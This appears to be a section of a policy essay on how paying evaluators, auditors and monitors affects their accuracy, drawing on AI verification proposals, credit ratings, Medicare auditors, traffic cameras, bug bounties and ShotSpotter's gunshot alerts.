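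Several bills and proposals would give private evaluators an official role as independent verification organizations, or IVOs. A government would set safety outcomes and license IVOs to check whether AI developers meet them. In most versions, the developer would choose and pay its IVO.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, thinks letting developers choose and pay their evaluators is a serious mistake. Weil is a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which published the essay. He argues that an independent verification organization (IVO) has reason to grade gently because it needs repeat business from the developers it clears, and that a developer who shops around will find one that does. Competition would then make IVOs laxer, though it is meant to improve them. If certification also shields developers from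 lawsuits, he argues, they would stop looking for the cheapest ways to reduce risk and do only what certification requires.

The government could revoke the licence of any IVO that grades too easily, but Weil argues that the regulator would need enough expertise to second-guess technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. A government with such a regulator would have much less reason to outsource the work.

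Supporters of company-paid evaluation often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products although manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil attributes UL's success to the fact that the people who buy a product are usually the people it might hurt. They want a mark they can trust, so manufacturers pay for rigorous tests. Much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who aren't customers, such as a company that a rogue model attacks, so customers put less pressure on developers. Weil would prefer that the checking be done by insurers, who would have to pay for the harm.

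PIP fits this explanation badly. The implants endangered the women who bought them, but those women's interest in safety did not make the certifier thorough. Patients presumably cannot tell a thorough inspection from a superficial one when both end in the same certificate. If so, customers' self-interest is a weaker safeguard than Weil suggests, so his worry about developers choosing their own verifiers applies more widely than he says.

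Hadfield and Clark (2026) defend the licensed model in *Regulatory Markets*. Hadfield is an academic who developed the idea, and Clark works at Anthropic, a likely customer. In their scheme, private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because each must show that it achieves the government's required outcomes to get and keep a licence. The government would audit the regulators and could suspend or revoke the licence of one that failed.

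*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers that submit to a government-authorised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The government could authorise as many bodies as it liked and let them compete on things like cost and technical standards. Ball, who wrote the proposal while a fellow at Fathom, says it contains safeguards against a race to the bottom.

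Fathom has moved some way towards Weil's position. It criticises an OpenAI proposal that would let developers hire their own auditor, and prefers licensed evaluators with rules to protect their financial independence. It also wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, and concedes that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary tier "more naturally than the mandatory one". This is a large concession because a lenient verdict would matter most for catastrophic risks.

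In the threshold formula, the threat of losing a licence adds to M, the expected penalty for a miss. With lost business of 45, M would have to rise from 90 to 540 to bring the threshold back to 0.10. The increase is ten times the lost business because an evaluator that reports a 10% suspicion loses the business for certain, while one that stays silent has only a 10% chance of having missed a real problem. If the regulator discovers one miss in ten, the licence would have to be worth 4,500, or fifty times the renewal. A licence could be worth that much to an IVO with many clients and a long future, but this is less likely for a small one.

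Hadfield and Clark argue that a government's threat to close a private regulator is credible only if the government has the expertise to measure outcomes, the market is large enough to support several regulators, and developers can switch between them fairly easily. Otherwise, closing one could leave its clients without a regulator, and the government might not dare to do it. But easy switching also makes it easier for developers to shop for a lenient regulator.

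### Reputation and competition in the ratings market

Rating agencies have long said that their reputation keeps them honest. In 1995 a former Moody's executive called the agency's track record its "bread and butter". Some evidence supports this. Covitz and Harrison, cited by Becker and Milbourn, found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002. The two agencies faced only modest competition for much of that period.

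Then a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival. Its share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn could compare industries to see how the other two agencies responded.

Where Fitch gained more of the market, the older agencies' ratings rose. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five, or about one in nine in a stricter comparison that tracked the same firms over time. Ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. In one version of the analysis, they became much less useful for predicting default. Firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safe investments when Fitch's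 share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Ordinary shopping for lenient ratings cannot explain this, because Moody's and S&P rate practically every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer could add a Fitch rating but could not remove a harsh one from Moody's or S&P. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely cause is that competition reduced the rewards for a good reputation. Careful work costs money now and pays off later through the business that a trusted name attracts, so it is a poorer investment when rivals may take that business. Unlike a bond issuer, a developer choosing among IVOs could drop a strict one altogether.

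*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) disputes the first of these results. It argues that unobserved features of an industry can affect both Fitch's market share and the ratings, and finds no relation between the two after controlling for this. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule out such effects, partly by predicting Fitch's later growth from its position in 1995. It is therefore uncertain whether competition inflated ratings. The loss of predictive power is a separate finding, but it relies on the same measure of competition and could have the same weakness.

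Competition has improved accuracy elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn point to a study of insurance ratings, which became more informative when S&P entered as a second agency. Another study found that competition helps among equity analysts, who forecast companies' performance. But investors who use the analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly. The forecasts are also short-term, so everyone soon learns who was right, while it can take ten or twenty years to find out whether a bond rating was accurate.

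An IVO that judges catastrophic risk is more like a rating agency than an equity analyst, because the developer it judges is also its client and it might never find out whether its judgments were right. Supporters of IVOs also rely on both reputation and competition, but reputation depends on future profits that competition may erode. One or two rivals might be healthy and six might be too many, but nobody knows the right number for AI.

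The ratings evidence is a weaker test of licensing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gave selected agencies an official status that allowed regulators and investors to rely on their ratings, but this did not prevent the problems that Becker and Milbourn found. Hadfield and Clark could fairly answer that this status never depended on how well an agency predicted defaults, whereas their licences would depend on results. That answer is convincing for self-driving cars, because a government can count accidents. It is less convincing for their own example of frontier models, in which an expert group would judge whether a testing company's work "warrants high confidence" that a model would not help someone make a biological weapon. There would be few if any failures to count, and the government would be relying on the kind of expert judgement that Weil doubts it can supply.

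### Measuring the bias in AI evaluation

No published study appears to have measured this bias in AI evaluation. The closest thing to direct testimony is in *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose contributors include staff of the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. It says that evaluators may face implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access to models. This is informed opinion, and the paper does not estimate how often the pressure changes a report. Weil, Ball and a representative of Fathom also contributed to the paper, which favors payment models that avoid direct dependence on the audited company, although contributors need not agree with every claim in it.

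Favouritism toward paying clients is harder to detect in AI evaluation than in credit ratings. Researchers who studied ratings could compare two agencies' judgments of thousands of bonds and check those judgments against defaults. AI evaluators have had only a handful of engagements, under private contracts and often with no second opinion. Even a rise in favourable reports would be hard to interpret, because it might reflect safer models rather than more lenient evaluators.

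An experiment would avoid much of this difficulty. Researchers could give several evaluators the same test transcripts, tell half of them that the developer is paying and will choose next year's evaluator, and tell the rest that a neutral body will do both. Any consistent difference between the two groups in the number or severity of problems reported would estimate the bias. Researchers have already run a larger experiment of this kind on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The auditors reported more truthfully when factories no longer chose or paid them.

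## When the contractor is paid for each detection

A contractor paid for each problem it finds has little reason to hide any, so the risk shifts from under-reporting to over-reporting. Nobody appears to have measured this in AI evaluation. The best evidence comes from Medicare, the US federal health insurer for older and disabled people, and there is some from traffic cameras and the bounties that software companies pay for security flaws.

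### Medicare's recovery auditors

Medicare pays most bills without anyone reading the medical records. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, manually reviews less than 0.3% of claims each year, according to its *Recovery Auditing in Medicare Fee-For-Service for Fiscal Year 2016*. Since 2009, CMS has hired private firms nationwide, called recovery audit contractors, to review bills it has already paid and identify money it should not have spent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Program*, Medicare's administrative contractors had historically worked to a fixed annual budget, but Congress required CMS to pay these auditors a contingent fee.

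The fee is a percentage of the money recovered, and it was 9% to 12.5% in the contracts studied in *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023). By 2016 the base rates were 10.4% to 14.4% for most claims and 15.4% to 18.9% for medical equipment. Auditors also earn a fee when they find that Medicare paid too little. In *Exploring the Impact of the RAC Program on Hospitals Nationwide* (American Hospital Association, 2014), surveyed hospitals lost about $5,600 on average when an auditor rejected a claim after reading the records. An auditor with a 12% fee would earn $672 from that finding.

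In 2011 Medicare let the auditors challenge hospital stays as medically unnecessary. Medicare pays a fixed amount for most stays, whatever their length, so stays of a day or two were very profitable for hospitals. The auditors' software flagged suspicious claims, and a nurse or medical coder then read the records. In 2011, 57% of these reviews found nothing wrong, 37% found an overpayment and 6% an underpayment. An auditor earns nothing from a correct bill, so the fee at least encourages it to choose carefully which claims to review.

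Between 2010 and 2012, the number of audits rose more than sixfold, and the money reclaimed from hospitals rose from $229 million to $3.15 billion a year. Medicare had just opened its largest category of spending to the auditors, so this surge does not prove over-reporting. Hospitals appealed in large numbers because they thought the auditors were denying valid claims.

### The dispute over appeals

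Medicare and the hospitals published very different figures for how often the auditors were wrong.

| Period | Who counted | Findings appealed | Appeals won by providers | Problem with the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Medicare | 6.3% | 43.4% | Omits pending appeals |
| 2011 | Hospitals | 33% | 75% | Voluntary survey |
| 2013 | Medicare | 30.7% | 18.1% | Can count one claim at several levels of appeal |
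| To September 2014 | Hospitals | 48% | 70% | 59% of appeals still pending |

Multiplying the percentages in the first row suggests that providers overturned 2.7% of the auditors' findings. The second row suggests 25%, if the undecided appeals succeeded at the same rate as the decided ones. Becker's Hospital Review, which reported both sets of figures, noted that Medicare's count covered all providers and left out appeals still in progress.

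The success rate for 2013 depends on whether it is measured against appeals, claims appealed or all overpayment findings. According to Snell's *CMS releases FY2013 RAC report to Congress*, providers began appeals on 500,629 claims that year, but the total across all levels of appeal was 836,849. A hospital that loses twice and wins at the third level could therefore add three appeals and one win to the count. An 18.1% success rate on the larger total is about 151,000 successful appeals, which is equal to 30% of the claims newly appealed that year, or 9% of all overpayment findings.

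According to the hospitals' 2014 figures, about 14% of all findings had already been overturned on appeal, and the share would reach 34% if the pending appeals succeeded at the same rate. The American Hospital Association cautions that appeals hospitals withdrew to submit a corrected bill may affect its success rate.

None of these percentages measures the auditors' precision. Hospitals presumably appeal their strongest cases, so the success rate among appeals probably overstates how often the auditors are wrong. But hospitals may also accept wrong findings that cost too much to fight. The average finding made by software alone was worth only $688. A government inspector's figures for 2010 and 2011 were close to Medicare's. DecisionHealth took them as a sign that the auditors were more accurate than critics alleged, but Healthcare Finance News pointed out that the inspector had not determined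 whether the findings were correct.

Medicare also pays an independent contractor to check the auditors' decisions. In 2022 the five audit regions received accuracy scores between 96.8% and 98.9%, according to CMS's *Appendices* to that year's report to Congress. Yet providers fully won 21,547 of the 57,466 first-level appeals decided that year, or 37%. Those wins equal about 10% of the claims on which Medicare collected overpayments, and the overturned sums equal a quarter of the money collected. These ratios are rough, since some decisions concerned findings from earlier years, but they are hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 98%. Perhaps providers produced new documents on appeal, or the people deciding appeals read Medicare's rules more generously than the people scoring accuracy. A payer that relied on the accuracy scores alone would think the auditors much more accurate than would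 a payer that also looked at appeals.

### Savings and costs

Even a fairly inaccurate auditor might be worth hiring if it prevents enough waste. Shi tested this by comparing neighbouring hospitals across the borders between audit regions, before and after the 2011 expansion. A different firm covered each region, and some were much more aggressive than others. When the share of admissions audited rose by one percentage point, hospitals cut admissions by about 2%.

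Every dollar that Medicare spent on these audits saved it $24 to $29. About a tenth of the savings came from reclaimed payments, and the rest from admissions that hospitals stopped making.

Hospitals spent an extra $178 to $218 on administration for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of this was a one-off cost in 2011, which Shi attributes largely to investments such as software that checks whether an admission meets Medicare's rules.

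To find out whether patients suffered, Shi used a 2013 rule that exempted stays spanning two midnights from this kind of audit. A patient who reached the emergency department just after midnight was less likely to qualify for the exemption than one who came just before. Florida hospitals responded by admitting fewer of the after-midnight patients, up to 25% fewer among those of medium severity. These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. The data did not record deaths, so the study could have missed some harm, but it is good evidence that many of the admissions the hospitals avoided would have been unnecessary.

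The study is much weaker evidence for the contingent fee. All of the auditors had one, so the study cannot show what they would have done for a flat fee. Their audit rates differed even though their fees were similar, so something other than the fee must also have affected how aggressive they were. The auditors also earned nothing from deterring admissions, which produced most of the savings.

### Returning the fee after a lost appeal

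During a pilot from 2005 to 2008, an auditor had to return its fee if it lost at the first level of appeal, but not if it lost at a later level. Medicare then changed the rule to require auditors to return the fee after a loss at any level, according to AAPC's *RACs Can No Longer Keep Fees After Losing Appeals, CMS Says*. Under CMS's *Statement of Work (SOW)* (2025), which sets the terms for recent contracts, the auditor is also not paid until the second level of appeal is over or the provider has missed the deadline to appeal.

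Requiring an auditor to return its fee when a finding is overturned is a weak deterrent to wrong findings. Suppose an auditor earns a $672 fee for a wrong finding that has a 50% chance of being overturned on appeal. The auditor keeps the fee half the time, so the finding is still worth $336 on average, before the cost of the work. With fee return alone, the expected penalty for a false report in the threshold formula can never exceed the bonus, so the reporting threshold cannot rise above zero. To make this finding worthless, Medicare would have to charge the auditor a further $672 whenever it lost. The 2025 contract does impose one real cost by requiring the auditor to take part in most of the appeals that reach a judge.

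The contract also offers small rewards for accuracy. Medicare expects an accuracy score of at least 95% and adds 0.2 percentage points to the fee for each point above that, so a perfect score would earn one extra percentage point. It adds another 0.1 points for each point above 90% in the share of appealed decisions that are upheld at the first level. An auditor can earn 1.5 points, more than the maximum for either measure, by reviewing claims less than six months old. Medicare wants recent claims reviewed because it thinks they have the most influence on providers' behaviour, but it is odd to pay more for this than for a perfect accuracy score.

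The 2022 results were also far from the 90% target, as only 52% of first-level decisions went fully against the provider. An earlier contract, described in AAPC's *Here's How RAC Reimbursement Works and Affects You*, counted only reversals caused by the auditor misapplying Medicare policy, so an auditor could lose many appeals and still meet its target.

Medicare limits how many records an auditor may request, and now sets lower limits for providers with few denied claims. Hospitals had long wanted this change, which the Federation of American Hospitals' *Medicare Recovery Audit Contractor Program* lists among the reforms. The lower limits spare careful hospitals some paperwork, but they may also give the auditor a new reason to deny claims, since a higher denial rate lets it request more records from the same hospital. That incentive would depend on whether Medicare leaves overturned denials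 out of the denial rate.

### AI vendors paid to prevent spending

In January 2026 Medicare began a six-state pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in which private firms use AI to help decide, usually beforehand, whether certain treatments meet its rules. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the firms receive a share of the spending that their refusals prevent. The newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which campaigns against the pilot, puts this share at up to 25%. Its article *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* also reports that Medicare's actuary warned that the firms had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

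The agency has copied several protections from the older programme. A vendor loses its payment if an appeal succeeds, and inaccurate or late decisions can reduce its payment rate. It receives only one payment per patient for a given service, so it cannot profit by refusing the same request repeatedly. A clinician must confirm every refusal, though the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them.

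Fee return probably works less well under WISeR than in recovery audits. A hospital facing a recovery audit has already treated the patient, so it has a good reason to appeal to keep its money. Under WISeR, a provider that is refused permission can appeal only if it performs the treatment anyway and submits a claim (DLA Piper, 2026). If the patient gives up, the provider has no claim to appeal, and the vendor keeps its payment. Providers can resubmit a request as often as they like, which helps those with the time to do it.

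The first results are ambiguous. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a comparison of the pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, use of epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other targeted services by 19.5%. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, patients and doctors describe errors and long waits, but a hurried launch could have caused those under any payment system. The National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) reports that a House committee voted in June to cut off the pilot's funding.

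### Traffic cameras and per-ticket fees

Private firms run many of the traffic cameras in American cities. A camera photographs a car that seems to have run a red light or broken the speed limit, the firm's staff screen the images, and a police officer usually approves the ticket. Under a per-ticket contract, the firm receives a fixed sum for each ticket that the city issues or the driver pays.

San Diego paid its traffic camera contractor, Lockheed Martin IMS, $70 of each $271 fine. In 2001 Judge Ronald Styn excluded the camera evidence in about 300 cases, citing the fee and the city's lack of control over the system. Since 2004 California has banned contracts that pay a camera supplier by the number of tickets issued or the revenue raised. Illinois and Florida have similar bans.

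Some cities compromised on "cost-neutral" contracts, under which the city owes a flat monthly fee but never pays more than the cameras bring in. Suppose the fee is $5,000 and the city receives $100 per ticket. The firm then earns $100 from each of the first 50 tickets in a month and nothing from any after that. On a quiet road that produces fewer than 50 tickets a month, the firm is in effect paid per ticket.

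A ban on contingent fees can be avoided if it is worded too narrowly. Maryland law forbade such fees where a contractor operated the speed cameras, so some local governments said that they operated the cameras themselves and kept paying contractors for each ticket. A 2014 law closed this gap and added a penalty for errors, which Medicare's auditors do not face. If more than 5% of the violations that a contractor submits in a year are erroneous, it owes damages of at least half the fine for each erroneous one.

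There seems to be no good study of whether these bans changed the number or accuracy of tickets. Baltimore paid its contractor for each ticket, and a 2012 audit of its speed cameras estimated that more than 10% of tickets were wrong. That error rate is high, but the audit did not compare Baltimore's cameras with similar ones run for a flat fee, and faulty equipment makes mistakes however the city pays for it.

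A flat fee also does not remove the city's own interest in fines. In 2014 Chicago's inspector general found that the city had told a new contractor to accept violations where the yellow light had lasted 2.9 seconds, down from the previous minimum of 3.0. The change produced about 77,000 extra tickets worth $7.7 million, although Illinois law already prohibited per-ticket fees.

The camera company Redflex bribed a Chicago official, John Bills, to help it win and expand its contract with the city, and in 2016 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The case is about how cities choose contractors and is little evidence of how the fee affects ticketing. People sometimes cite it against per-ticket fees, but a company also has a reason to bribe an official for a profitable contract when the profit comes from a monthly charge.

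### Bounties for software and AI flaws

When someone reports a security flaw for a bounty, the software's owner, or a platform such as HackerOne acting for it, tries to reproduce the flaw and pays only if it is real. The payment usually depends on severity. Many programmes use a ten-point scale on which 9 or above is critical and anything below 4 is low. A reporter gains nothing from an invalid report, but can gain a lot by persuading the owner that a flaw of medium severity is of high severity. The owner saves money by downgrading the flaw, and it often makes the final decision.

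If several people report the same flaw, most programmes pay only the first. This stops friends from selling the same discovery twice. It also rewards speed, since a researcher who spends another week investigating a flaw may lose the whole bounty to someone who reports it today.

Bounties for flaws in AI models follow similar rules, but companies have more control over who takes part. In a 2025 programme covering GPT-5, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first participant who met its strictest standard, $10,000 to the first team that met a looser one, and smaller discretionary awards for partial success. Participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. In a programme the same year, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified finding. Setting the standard in advance avoids most arguments about whether a finding counts, but when only the first success earns a prize, participants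 have no reason to look for a second.

### When AI made reports cheap

The time it took to write a plausible report used to discourage people from submitting bad ones for bounties. Suppose a report has a 5% chance of earning $1,000, so it is worth $50 on average. Nobody would spend $200 of labour on it, but if a language model can write it for $1, it makes sense to send it and a hundred more like it.

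The owner still has to read every report. The maintainers of curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data, opened a bounty in 2019 that led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments. In earlier years more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in long, confident reports of flaws that AI had invented. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that each report occupied three or four volunteers for half an hour or more. If three people each spend half an hour on every report, finding one real vulnerability takes about 10 hours of reading when 15% of reports are valid, and 30 hours when 5% are.

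Stenberg first required reporters to disclose their use of AI and threatened to ban anyone who sent rubbish. This did not help enough, so curl ended its bounty in January 2026 to remove the financial reason for sending bad reports. It still accepted reports but no longer paid for them.

AI was only part of the problem. In 2025 Stenberg praised a researcher whose AI tools had found dozens of genuine bugs in curl. Those reports were better because the researcher had checked the findings. By spring 2026 Stenberg was describing much less rubbish but a new difficulty, a flood of reports that were often good. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty, because the AI tools had also become much better.

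Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, instead began to require a minimum score on HackerOne's measure of the quality of a reporter's past submissions. This discourages bad reports without charging a fee, but it also shuts out some capable newcomers. In March 2026 the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had paid for flaws in open-source software, paused new submissions because AI was helping people find flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. Paying for detections can be a poor use of money, even if they are all accurate, when nobody has time to act on them.

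### Conditions for detection pay

Paying for detections works best when checking a finding takes little effort relative to the harm it could prevent. A software company can often confirm a security flaw in minutes by running the reporter's demonstration. Deciding whether a hospital stay was necessary takes a clinician and perhaps a judge. Checking an accusation that an AI model deceives its users could take even longer, and there is no appeal body to settle it.

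Someone with no stake in the outcome also has to rule on disputed findings. Medicare's appeals come closest to this, but they were slow. In the hospitals' 2014 survey, judges had exceeded the 90-day legal limit in more than 62% of the appeals that reached them. A city that keeps the fines is poorly placed to judge its camera contractor's findings, as is a software company deciding how much it owes for a flaw in its own product.

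Wrong findings must also cost the contractor something. In the bounty example, a $52 deposit, refunded only if the report is valid, would make the $1 report with a 5% chance of success unprofitable. A skilled researcher whose reports are valid 60% of the time would lose only about $21 in deposits per report on average. But the deposit gives the owner a new reason to reject valid reports, so it would be safe only if an independent referee judged them.

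An AI developer could meet these conditions for reproducible security flaws by publishing the test in advance, taking small deposits and sending disputes to an outside panel. It would still need to pay a flat fee for thorough searches that find nothing.

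## Flat-fee monitoring services and their accuracy guarantees

Firms that run monitoring software mostly sell it by subscription. A police department might pay a fixed annual price for gunshot sensors, or a company might pay one for software that watches its AI agents. Because the price doesn't depend on the number of alerts, the vendor can't earn more simply by raising more of them, which is the main problem with paying for each detection. But the vendor still wants the customer to renew, and it may owe a refund if its accuracy falls below a promised level. Renewal depends on what the customer can see of the system's work, and the refund depends on which errors the contract counts, so either can reward a vendor for sending too many alerts.

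### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose a company's AI agents take 1,000,000 actions in a month, and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so its precision is about 0.9%. The vendor could truthfully advertise the monitor as 99% accurate, because it classifies about 99% of all actions correctly.

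Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate on harmless actions produces many false alerts. The table shows the effect of lowering that rate.

| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |

All three monitors meet a guarantee of 95% detection. If an employee needs five minutes to check an alert, the first creates about 840 hours of work a month and the second about 90. The customer pays for those hours, so the guarantee gives the vendor no reason to reduce them.

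In the threshold formula, a contract that penalises only misses sets F, the cost of a false report, to zero. If there is also no bonus and no lost business, the reporting threshold is zero, and the vendor does best by reporting every suspicion. A customer tired of false alarms may cancel, which raises F above zero, but the customer first has to recognise the alarms as false, which is often difficult with gunshots.

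### Sacramento's gunshot contract

SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, sells police departments a gunshot detection service that is still called ShotSpotter. Its microphones pick up loud bangs across a neighbourhood. Software discards sounds that are clearly not gunfire and calculates where the others came from. A company employee then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police, usually within a minute.

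The City of Sacramento's *Agreement* (2025) sets out the terms that city staff put to the council that September. The price is $530,889 a year for 7.84 square miles, at $66,853 or $68,250 per square mile depending on the neighbourhood, and does not change with the number of alerts. At the 2020 to 2024 average of about 830 alerts a year, each alert would cost the city around $640.

SoundThinking promises Sacramento three standards. It will detect 90% of outdoor gunfire, excluding silenced guns and small calibres, and locate it to within 25 metres. It will review 90% of gunshot incidents within 60 seconds, and it will keep the system available 99.9% of the time. If it misses two or more of these standards in a quarter, Sacramento gets a free week of service, worth about $10,200, when it next renews.

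These terms are weak. The company could miss the detection target every quarter for five years and owe nothing, as long as its reviewers were quick and the system stayed online. Failing all three standards for a whole year would cost it less than 8% of that year's fee. A dissatisfied city that left would apparently get nothing, because the credit applies only to a renewal.

The guarantee also leaves out false alarms, because the definitions behind the 90% figure cover only shots that the system located accurately, located wrongly or missed. When a reviewer is unsure whether a sound was gunfire, the company sends the police an alert marked "probable gunfire". A good argument for this is that a missed shooting could leave a victim without help. But the company would face no penalty under the contract if most of those alerts were caused by fireworks.

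### How the scoring formula treats errors

New York's police department had a similar guarantee. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, the department divided the number of alerts by the number of alerts plus known misses, so a false alarm counted as a success.

In February 2022, SoundThinking sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and missed 30 known shootings, for a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts would have raised the score to the 90% target, even if all of them had been for fireworks rather than gunfire. There is no evidence that SoundThinking sent extra alerts to raise its score.

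Misses are hard to count as well. A miss counts only if the police learn of the shooting some other way and tell the company. SoundThinking says that 80% to 90% of gunfire is not reported to 911. Suppose there are 1,000 shootings, the system detects 700, and the police hear about 12% of the other 300, or 36. The company's score would be 700 out of 736, or 95%, although it detected only 70% of the shootings.

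The New York guarantee seems to have made SoundThinking pay attention to misses. The penalty was tougher than Sacramento's. If the company missed the 90% target in a borough in two months of a quarter, the city got back two weeks of that borough's fees, as a refund if it chose not to renew. SoundThinking fell short in Manhattan in 30 of the 41 months to December 2022. It moved and replaced sensors in Harlem, where noise and dense buildings had interfered with detection, and in the first half of 2023 it exceeded 90% in all five boroughs. But extra alerts also raise the score, so the improvement does not prove that the system missed fewer shootings.

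SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a reply to a police reform group, says the company's guarantee counts both false alarms and misses, and that customers pay less if accuracy falls below 90%. That description does not match the definitions in Sacramento's contract or the formula in New York's. Other cities may have better terms, but someone would still have to decide which alerts were false, even under a formula that counted false alarms.

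### Disputed alerts in Chicago and New York

SoundThinking says that its system is 97% accurate and that only 0.5% of its alerts are false. It bases these figures on customers' complaints. When a police department reports a possible error, the company investigates and decides whether there was one. It assumes that every other alert was correct.

The company hired a consultancy, Edgeworth Economics, to check its calculations. *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) confirmed an accuracy of 97.63% for 2022 and found that customers had reported 0.36% of that year's alerts as false. Edgeworth also tested whether customers who rarely complain had inflated the accuracy figure. When it raised their complaint rate to that of a customer at the 10th percentile and assumed that every extra complaint was justified, accuracy fell by less than 1%. This is a sensible check, but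 it only compares customers with one another. If most police departments fail to report most false alarms, raising the lowest complaint rates to the 10th percentile will barely change the total. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) argue that customers' error reports cannot replace rigorous testing, and that the company has not published false-alarm and miss rates measured under realistic conditions.

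When Chicago's Office of Inspector General studied police responses to ShotSpotter alerts, the city was SoundThinking's largest customer, with a three-year, $33 million contract. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) reports that police responded to 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021 and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases. That is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. The inspector general also found that frequent alerts had changed how some officers perceived people in the areas concerned, a harm to residents who have no part in the contract.

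SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* objects that an alert is not false just because officers found nothing. The shooter may have picked up the shell casings, or witnesses may have left or refused to talk. SoundThinking also says that its alerts led Chicago police to more than 800 gunshot victims whom nobody had reported to 911. It adds that officers would soon stop trusting a system that kept sending them on pointless calls.

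The 9.1% figure is closer to a minimum than to the system's actual precision, so SoundThinking is right to reject it as a measure of precision. But the company also argues that an alert is itself evidence of gunfire, because it comes with a recording, a time and a location. If an alert counts as proof of its own accuracy, a visit to the scene can never show that it was wrong.

New York's records are more useful because they separate alerts that officers could not confirm from alerts that they judged to be something else, such as firecrackers. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings, could not confirm 771 and rejected 47. The share of alerts that were real shootings could therefore have been anywhere from 13% to 95%, depending on how many of the unconfirmed alerts were real. The rejected alerts alone are 5% of the total, ten times the false-alarm rate that SoundThinking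 claims. One month in one city cannot disprove a national figure, but it suggests that many false alarms never reach the company's records. Officers spent about 427 hours on the alerts that they rejected or could not confirm.

A customer may also want an alert to be classified as real gunfire. ACLU's *Four Problems with the ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System* describes a 2016 trial in which the company's expert admitted that it had reclassified a sound from a helicopter to a bullet at the request of the police. The expert said such changes happened "all the time" because the company trusted its police customers. SoundThinking says it has never manipulated incident data. An honest correction would be indistinguishable in the records from a favour to a client, which is a good reason to have a third party decide on reclassifications.

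An outside auditor would need the recordings. Sacramento's terms let the city share alert data with other police forces investigating crimes, groups that support victims, and local violence-prevention and outreach groups, but they don't list auditors.

### What customers see at renewal

In February 2026, the police chief of Sparks, Nevada, asked the city council to renew its contract with SoundThinking. He showed a dashboard with 32 months of statistics. A resident objected that the dashboard left out false alarms. Shaw (2026), in *Sparks City Council Renews SoundThinking Inc. Contract*, reports that the council then voted unanimously for another three years, at $1.19 million.

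Sacramento's staff made a similar case, listing as achievements of the technology 4,136 alerts over five years, including 3,529 for which no resident had called the police. They took the second figure as a sign that the system detects gunfire nobody reports. But false alerts would also raise that figure, since nobody calls the police about a gunshot that did not happen. A monitor that sends more alerts will look busier by this measure, whether or not it finds more crime.

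SoundThinking (2026) announced renewals worth more than $23 million in July 2026 and said every renewal reflected a customer's decision to keep investing in measurable value. The company has also cited a 99% customer retention rate as a sign that the system works well. A high retention rate is weak evidence of this if customers renew without knowing how often the alerts are right. Buchanan (2026), in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, notes that there is limited data to show the technology is effective.

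Some customers do leave, however. SoundThinking (2026) reported that its revenue fell 8% to $23.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, largely because several customers had not renewed or had delayed renewing. Denver is phasing out ShotSpotter by the end of 2026. Its police found shell casings after 6,672 of 25,217 alerts, or about 26%, and made 655 arrests, according to CBS News' *Denver's ShotSpotter gunshot detection system contract set to expire* (2026). That is much higher than Chicago's rate for gun crimes, though the two cities counted different things. Denver plans to invite bids for new technology, so it has not clearly rejected gunshot detection.

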